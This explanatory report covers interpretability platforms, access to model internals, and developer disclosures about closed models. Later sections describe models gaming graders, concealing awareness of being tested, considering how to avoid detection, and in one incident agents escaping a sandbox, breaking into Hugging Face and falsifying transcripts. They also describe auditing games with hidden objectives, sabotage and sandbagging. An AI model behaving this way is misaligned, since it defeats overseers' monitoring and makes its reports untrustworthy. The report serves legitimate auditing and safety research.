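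Few new dictionaries have appeared since mid-2026. Shabalin and Piotrowski released the transcoders from their October paper under the permissive MIT licence. Otherwise, Neuronpedia's home page in late November has no suite newer than the Gemma 4 SAEs, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page dates to June. Its recent additions mostly use other methods:

- Anthropic's Jacobian Lens, from July, lists the concepts that a model seems to be holding in mind at each token. Someone has to fit it to each model, and by July Neuronpedia had versions for 36, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama.
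- In November the site added 8.6 million raw MLP neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from community researchers.
- *ICA Lens*, by Liu, Han and colleagues, finds directions with independent component analysis, an established statistical method, and is meant to be tried before paying for a large dictionary.

These tools are sometimes available for larger models before dictionaries are. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), by Neuronpedia's founder, demonstrates the Jacobian Lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for which Neuronpedia lists no dictionary. Counting only dictionaries therefore makes outsiders' tools look somewhat older than they are.

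Even when better models are available, researchers may not use them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, about 61% studied only open-weight models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Stronger open-weight models were available for much of that time, so the group suspects that engineering and hardware difficulties were part of the reason. Their survey dates from 2024, before most of the releases above.

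### Following one latent through Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets researchers search more than 50 million latents in two ways, for example to check whether Llama 3.1 8B has a latent for a particular first name. One method compares a query with the text of the labels. The other runs a passage through the model and lists the latents that respond most strongly, so it can also find poorly labeled latents.

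A search for "Henri" could lead to latent 26289 in Llama Scope's dictionary for layer 18. Its Neuronpedia page has the label 'the presence of the name "Henri" or its variations', written by GPT-4o-mini. Pages like this also show the passages that activate the latent most strongly, how often it is active, and which next tokens it makes more likely.

The passages come from a limited sample of text. For a wider Llama Scope dictionary one layer earlier, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent active once in a million tokens would have about three examples in such a sample, and someone could easily write a convincing but wrong label from so few.

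The researcher can check the label by typing new sentences and seeing which tokens activate the latent. For this latent, useful tests might include:

- "Henri Matisse moved to Nice", which should activate it on the first name.
- "Henry moved to Nice", which tests whether the latent really covers variations of the name.
- "Matisse moved to Nice", which should leave it inactive. If "Matisse" activates it, the latent may have more to do with French painters than with a name.

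Neuronpedia gave a real example of such a test when it announced the platform. A latent in layer 9 of GPT-2 seemed to be about Star Wars, and a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine activated it on those names. This is good evidence that the latent responds to Star Wars, but it doesn't show whether the latent also responds to other science fiction.

Labels on Neuronpedia vary in quality, and many have no score. Another GPT-2 latent has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "internet links or technical terms", and GPT-4o-mini as "references to technical specifications and product details". Neither label has a score, so a visitor has to read the passages to decide between them.

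Visitors can request a new label from a different language model or have an existing label scored. In May 2026 the site added experimental scores based on natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic designed. Each is a pair of models, one that turns activations into text and another that turns the text back into activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), the site's staff report that one of their three scoring methods works poorly and the other two work acceptably, and that they don't know why the approach works.

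### Steering, circuits and bulk data

Reading a latent's activity shows what the latent responds to. Steering tests what it does, by adding the latent's direction to the model's activations:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation vector, d is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. If the "Henri" label is right, a moderate positive α should make the model more likely to mention someone called Henri. Neuronpedia offers steering for many of its models and also lets users upload their own directions.

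For some models, Neuronpedia users can trace circuits by entering a prompt. The site then draws a graph of the latents that led to the model's next token. At first this worked for only a few models, including Gemma 2 2B, but by January 2026 an update to the underlying software had extended it to Gemma 3 (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Neuronpedia also displays some finished graphs of Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku from an Anthropic paper. Visitors can explore these graphs but can't trace new prompts, which would require access to the model.

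Everything on Neuronpedia is also available through an API, so a researcher can write a program that tests a latent on hundreds of sentences. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, it limited each request to four prompts of 256 tokens. The natural language autoencoders have a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, for a total of 1,920 tokens. That is enough to study a conversation but far too little for a large dataset, although researchers can ask for a higher limit.

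Researchers who study whole dictionaries can download Neuronpedia's labels, example passages and statistics in bulk. The collection has grown to more than five terabytes. With these downloads, they can compare labels across thousands of latents without running any model.

### Running experiments on shared hardware

Neuronpedia works best for questions that its pages and API already support. NDIF lets researchers write their own experiments using NNsight, a free Python package. Researchers specify what they want to read or change inside a model, and NDIF runs the experiment on its own machines.

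Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate this with Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the experiment sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's continuation, so that it produces "lie", for example, where it would have produced "truth". The process has four steps:

1. The researcher writes the change in ordinary Python and marks which results to save. NNsight records the instructions without carrying them out.
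2. NNsight turns them into a graph, a compact description of the operations and where they connect to the model, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the graph together with the model, which is already in memory. A large model may be spread over many GPUs, but the researcher doesn't have to manage this.
4. NDIF sends back only the saved results.

NDIF makes this affordable by loading one copy of a model and letting many people use it at once. On an ordinary supercomputer, each group reserves its own machines and loads its own copy. A model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of GPU memory before anyone runs an experiment.

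In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page listed Llama 3.1 405B among its hosted models, but none of the releases above includes a dictionary for it. NDIF also lists DeepSeek-R1 models. Researchers need a free key for access, and they can ask NDIF to load other open models, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

A researcher could also apply a published dictionary on NDIF's machines and save only the active latents. For Goodfire's 70B SAE, that would be about 121 latents per token instead of 8,192 numbers. Collecting enough activations to train a new dictionary would be harder, because 33 TB, the amount Goodfire stored for Kimi K2, would take a long time to download.

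NDIF hosts only open models, so it can't help with a closed one.

### When hosted access is partial, or ends

A dictionary's presence on a platform doesn't mean that people can do everything with it. The table compares the main forms of access.

| Form of access | Read stored examples | Test new text | Steer | Use a dictionary of one's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's DeepSeek R1 databases | Yes | No | No | No |
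| Neuronpedia without live inference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Neuronpedia with live inference | Yes | Yes, within limits | For supported models | Only if Neuronpedia agrees to host it |
| NDIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A private copy of the model | If someone has published them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Goodfire made the databases because few independent researchers can run DeepSeek R1. Goodfire says the databases contain the passages that most strongly activate each latent. Someone with a laptop can read these passages and guess what a latent represents, but testing the guess on new text requires running R1. The passages also leave out the latent's weaker activations.

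Users also depend on the host to provide the correct files. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong version of one of its R1 SAEs and replaced it on 17 April 2025, so anyone who had analysed the first file would have had to start again.

Qwen-Scope is only partly hosted. By June 2026, Neuronpedia had labels for three of Qwen-Scope's 272 layers, one each from the 2B, 9B and 27B models of the Qwen3.5 series. A researcher interested in any other layer can download the dictionary but has to find or pay for the labels.

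That month, Neuronpedia's page for *Qwen-Scope* also had a notice that live inference was not enabled, with an invitation to request it. The notice may be unreliable, because the same words appeared on Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page in January 2026, two months after the Neuronpedia newsletter *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced that inference was working for that dictionary. It could be default text that nobody updated. Either way, a visitor who believed the notice would think that testing the latents was impossible.

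Hosted access can end, as it did with Goodfire's own service. In December 2024 the company began offering Llama 3.3 70B through an API that let customers search the model's latents and steer with them. One function, AutoSteer, found suitable latents for a behaviour and set their strengths automatically. According to a notice dated February 2026 on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company has deprecated both the API and the public demonstration, so the service lasted about 14 months at most.

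Even while the service was running, it left out about 3.5% of the latents in the 70B dictionary and about 30% of those in the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, including latents that were never active. Most of the harmful latents Goodfire removed concerned graphic descriptions of crime. A researcher who studies how models produce such text might need those latents, and Goodfire invited safety researchers to request the full version by email.

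The dictionaries remained available after the service ended because Goodfire had published their weights in January 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* directed users to the company's API for documentation and example notebooks. Anyone whose code relied on the API would have had to rewrite it, but they could still run the SAE on their own copy of Llama. By then, Neuronpedia also hosted the 70B version.

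Neuronpedia itself would be easier to replace. Its founder released the site's code and four terabytes of data so that others could run their own copies (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin, 2025). If the site closed, the labels and stored examples would survive, but someone else would have to pay for the GPUs that run live tests and steering.

### Who pays for the platforms and releases

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia. Its home page lists Decode Research (the organisation behind the site), Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Decode also accepts donations from the public. The cloud company Modal provided the computing time Chanin needed to train SAEs for two small Qwen3.5 models.

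Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia and is a major contributor of its tools, including the Jacobian Lens and the natural language autoencoders. Outsiders can use these tools there on open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, but not on Claude.

NDIF depends on public money through a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Its development team is at Northeastern University in Boston, and it uses computing capacity from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It is therefore less dependent on AI companies than Neuronpedia is, though it relies on them to keep publishing weights.

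Google paid for the Gemma Scope suites itself, and it published the second one after its interpretability team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The team acknowledges this in Google DeepMind's announcement but still hopes the suite will be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues say that good open research followed the first Gemma Scope and that they also wanted to speed up more of it. The company's official announcement, Google DeepMind (2025), mentions auditing AI agents and defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

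These reasons are compatible with the team's change of priorities, since a team can doubt that inventing better SAEs is the best use of its time and still think existing ones are useful, especially to people who could never afford to train a full suite. Both suites are for Gemma, whose weights Google already makes public, so publishing the suites revealed nothing about the internals of Gemini, Google's closed-weight model family.

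## What do developers learn from inside closed models, and how much do they publish?

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of Gemini, GPT or Claude, so most of what they know about them comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic publishes the most. Its safety documents now cite measurements of Claude's activations as evidence, but the company keeps the activations and the tools it fitted to them private.

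### Two dictionaries from 2024

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents and read activations from the middle of the model. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When the team fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude's output identified the model as the bridge.

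Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of its latents were never active in the team's sample, leaving around 12 million that were. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. The team expected that finding all of Claude's features this way would take far more computing power than training Claude had.

Anthropic released the paper and a browser with example passages for selected latents. For one day, it also let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge latent turned up. It did not release the model's weights, activations or dictionaries, so readers could study the published examples but couldn't test a latent on a new sentence.

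OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI kept the GPT-4 dictionary private but released its training code, complete dictionaries for the much older GPT-2, and a website for browsing latents, including some from GPT-4.

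OpenAI's and Anthropic's dictionaries are still much larger than the ones outsiders can download. The largest in Gemma Scope 2 has about 1 million latents, compared with about 16 million in OpenAI's and 34 million in Anthropic's.

In later work at Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used a private dictionary to study how a suggestion of harm in multiple-choice questions affects Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 129 questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. Steering a single latent connected with refusal raised it to 93%. A customer with API access could have measured the drop, but only someone with access to the activations could have traced it to a latent and steered that latent to restore most of the accuracy.

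### Findings in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, usually published at release. Anthropic included a white-box section in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. According to the guide *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on a late training snapshot of the model, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, then used gradients to estimate which latents mattered most to what the model did. The labels on these latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

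Such analyses soon became routine, although they take up little space. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which about four cover white-box analysis. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards and Mythos is for vetted users.) These pages are part of a discussion of how reliable the rest of the alignment assessment is. Much of that assessment comes from observing the model in artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

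The newest figures on this problem come from the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic produced them:

1. Anthropic runs an automated audit, which puts the model through many test scenarios and saves a transcript of each.
2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal state in each transcript.
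3. A judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects this awareness to a specific choice the model made.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic treats this kind of awareness as a reason to trust its behavioural tests less, and these figures suggest the problem is growing. However, the comparison assumes that the tools and the judge work equally well on all four models.

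The 43% figure describes artificial audit scenarios, not everyday use, and test awareness doesn't necessarily make the model behave better. The card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers know the audit is less reliable but not how much to discount it. This is cheema's main complaint, along with confusing wording and incomplete results.

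Anthropic can measure the effect more directly by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the tests again. If bad behaviour increases, the awareness was probably holding it back. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports such experiments on its behavioural audit and on tests of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and biology knowledge. In the next version, Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, according to a summary by the technology site All Things How. This suggests that the ordinary tests made Opus 4.7 look more honest than it would be when it didn't suspect a test. But suppressing the representation can disturb other parts of the model's computation, so some of the increase may have a different cause.

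Another finding comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. It concerns training, during which an automatic grader scores much of the model's work. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, reports that Anthropic examined coding tasks with a high risk of gaming the grader. In about 24% of training episodes, the model's internals showed awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting it. The model almost never mentioned this in writing. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging, but not the code itself. This is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but good evidence that someone reading only the transcripts would miss most of this awareness.

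### What the risk reports add

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. The latest, published on 14 August 2026, has 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" in September.

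In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. White-box findings don't appear to have caused it. Observed behaviour still counts for more than interpretability in the overall rating, but interpretability helps Anthropic decide how far to trust its tests and explain what went wrong.

The August report also discloses an internal model called Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. The public can send prompts to most closed models, but not to Model 2.

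Anthropic leaves some material out of the public versions of these reports. The contents page of its February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "redacted". In an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help people misuse the model, or that was commercially sensitive and would bring too little public benefit if published. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to five passages missing from the public February report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

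### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of its own latents, and someone then has to work out what those latents mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary sentences. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

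1. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a short explanation, z.
2. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Its attempt is ĥ.
3. The training program computes the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². It rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error and adjusts the reconstructor to do better with the same text.

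The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Without preparation, copies of the model produce nonsense, so the team first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance in the activations.

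A high FVE doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because the training objective rewards only reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their explanations in other ways. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of another language, such as Russian. When the team changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one such prompt, the model still answered in Russian. They eventually found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

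The team also tested whether changing an explanation would change what the model wrote. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, and the explanation at the end of the line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then used the difference between the two to steer the model. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

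Anthropic has used NLAs to look for test awareness that Claude doesn't express. The essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that NLAs detected it on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The technology company Noqta reports about 16% for tests in which Claude could run destructive code. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so there is no correct answer to check these percentages against. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measured awareness fell when they made test prompts more realistic, as it should if the method works.

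NLAs also invent details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers read the explanations for repeated themes. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that if developers rewarded models for activations that look harmless when decoded, models might learn only to make the decoded text look harmless, and the method would lose its value for audits.

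Anthropic released the training code and trained NLAs for open-weight models, which a commenter on Hacker News lists as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic did not release the NLAs for Claude, which would be harder to share than an SAE. An SAE contains only directions and thresholds, so a developer could publish one and keep the model itself private. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is a modified copy of Opus 4.6, so anyone who downloaded it would have most of what Anthropic sells.

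Because of this design, outsiders need more than a feed of activations to build an NLA as Anthropic does. They also need copies of the model to train, which means having the weights or getting the developer to run the training.

### From taking models apart to monitoring them

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Dictionaries were central to that plan. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved over the past year towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main goals are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

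One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

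Recent incidents are another reason to look inside models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLA explanations showed it considering how to avoid detection, according to Anthropic's summary of the NLA work.

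Both aims make access to activations more important. As long as a model writes out its reasoning, an outside evaluator who can see the full text has much of the evidence the developer has. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, the developer can still examine them, but the outsider loses evidence. Better prompts can recover some of it, for example by showing that a model acts differently when a scenario looks less like a test.

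Developers with access to a model's internals may not examine them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and OpenAI's own 51 pages, and found no use of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated, all on a small scale. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

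Someone at OpenAI may have examined the activations, but neither report describes it. Reading the transcripts might have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running.

Not all of the new methods require a large dictionary. Anthropic's Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces its lists of concepts by estimating how changes in a layer's activations would affect the words the model might produce later. It averages these effects over many positions in a text to get one matrix per layer. Bergmann (2026) notes in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that Anthropic was only drawing an analogy between some of Claude's internal patterns and one theory of conscious thought, but many readers took the paper on the lens as a claim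 that Claude is conscious.

An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups, fits a matrix to each and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They released the code and the fitted lenses, with a demonstration on an open Qwen model.

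### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has continued to study its closed models with dictionaries. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated why training GPT-4o on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, made it behave badly in others. They compared the model's SAE latents before and after the training and found that one, which they connected with a "toxic persona", had become more active. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced the misbehaviour. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, by contrast, concern written reasoning, which can be read without interpretability tools.

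For its newer open models, the gpt-oss series, OpenAI has released the weights but left outsiders to build the dictionaries.

Google does almost the reverse. It has released far more dictionaries for its open models than either competitor, but its best-known published work on Gemini's internals uses a simpler tool called a probe. This is a small classifier that checks a model's activations for one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google found that existing probes often failed when the texts changed from short to long, and they designed versions that worked better on long texts. Google now uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini, but outsiders can't run them on Gemini's activations.

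Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction before Anthropic announced its own shift. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team can measure its progress. They also warn that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The model in the OpenAI incident was behaving this way, and Henry accepts that immature tools were part of the reason nobody appears to have read its activations.

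| Developer | Examples of what it reports about closed models | What it releases for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | White-box results in system cards; detailed studies of Claude | Code, NLAs and lenses for other companies' models |
| OpenAI | Dictionary studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o; monitorability of written reasoning | GPT-2 dictionaries and code; weights of gpt-oss |
| Google | Probes that detect misuse of Gemini | Gemma weights and two dictionary suites |

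### What an outsider would need to reproduce the 43%

The test-awareness result for Mythos 5.2 shows how these choices combine. To reproduce it, an outsider would need everything in the table below.

| Item | Status | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of test awareness and scoring scale | Published | The definition and the meaning of each range of scores |
| Results | Partly published | The share of transcripts at 6 or above for four models, but not every score |
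| Audit scenarios and transcripts | Partly published | A description of the audit, but not the full set |
| Instructions for the investigator and judge | Partly published | The scoring rules, but not the complete setup |
| Interpretability tools | Partly published | Methods, code and versions for open models, but not those fitted to Claude |
| The model's outputs | Partly available | Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users |
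| Training data | Partly published | A general description |
| Size and architecture | Withheld | Nothing that would let them rebuild the model |
| Weights, or a feed of activations | Withheld | Nothing for any of the four models |

The entries for training data and architecture are based partly on earlier cards. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos 5.1 as a mixture of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count and architecture of Mythos 5 as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training section of the newest card.

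Some of the missing items matter more than others. With activations from all four models, researchers could fit their own tools, write new scenarios and apply Anthropic's scoring rules. They could then check whether test awareness rises from one model to the next, even though their percentage would probably differ from 43%. Training data would matter more for explaining the rise, as it did when Anthropic traced Claude's unexpected Russian to faulty training examples.

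Anthropic could also allow a partial check without sharing the activations, by publishing a sample of transcripts with its tools' output at each step and the judge's scores. Outsiders could then score the same evidence and compare their scores with the judge's. They would still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the tools found inside the model.

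## How much does access to a model's internals improve an audit?

An outsider who can't see Claude's activations can still audit it by sending prompts and reading the answers. Researchers have tested how much such an audit misses by planting faults in models and comparing how often auditors with different kinds of access find them.

### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't be thorough. Nobody can test every possible prompt, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for failures that only unusual text sets off, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

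Access to the internals makes other methods possible. With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is much faster than trying changes at random. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can reveal abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

Interpretability might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Prompting can only show that the model didn't do this in the cases tested. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then have little information to tailor its answers to. However, a classifier can also fail because it is badly designed.

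Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should also have "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation, code and the results of internal tests. These let auditors trace a fault to its source or focus on what the developer hasn't tested.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access, which they call the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice and works the same way whatever the system's design. They do not settle when an audit needs more. Outsiders can also sometimes use the internals of an open-weight model to help test a closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who designed them on an open-weight model and then tried them on the closed ones.

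Casper and colleagues survey what each kind of access makes possible. They don't measure how many more faults an auditor would find with it.

### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known measurement comes from an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train a model). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API.

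This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team worked without the internals, and its failure may partly reflect its members' skill or luck. The game also varied access to the weights and the training data together. Training data is a form of outside-the-box access, so the result can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

Anthropic had AI agents play the game many times, because people can't replay it once they know the answer. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

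Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine that finds passages in the training data by meaning were both key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further checks. The wins can't be attributed to either tool alone, and an outsider who received only activations would not have the search engine. The percentages may also be too high for new cases, because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

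An auditor may need neither tool if the model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to conceal it. Two harmless versions served as controls. An automated auditor tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly from their actions and written reasoning.

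The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but those transcripts were lost among thousands of others. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so careful reading was what this audit needed most. Auditing is harder when models hide what they are doing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

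### Automated auditors with and without white-box tools

AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

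With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second language model to write varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three require more control over the prompt's format than a chat window provides, so an outsider might still have to ask the developer for that control.

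White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. The table shows the average change in success from five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | Down by 3.5 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Little change, at about 34% | Down by 3.8 percentage points |

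SAEs provided little benefit on any of these four types of model. They did help with one model, which was secretly hostile to AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

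An agent may also fail to use the right evidence when a tool finds it. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed active latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best current models, and a stronger one might have used this evidence.

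One white-box tool, which steered the model towards honesty, made the results much worse. With this tool, the model's answers often included confessions to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The tool thus produced false alarms, although Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

### When a model explains itself

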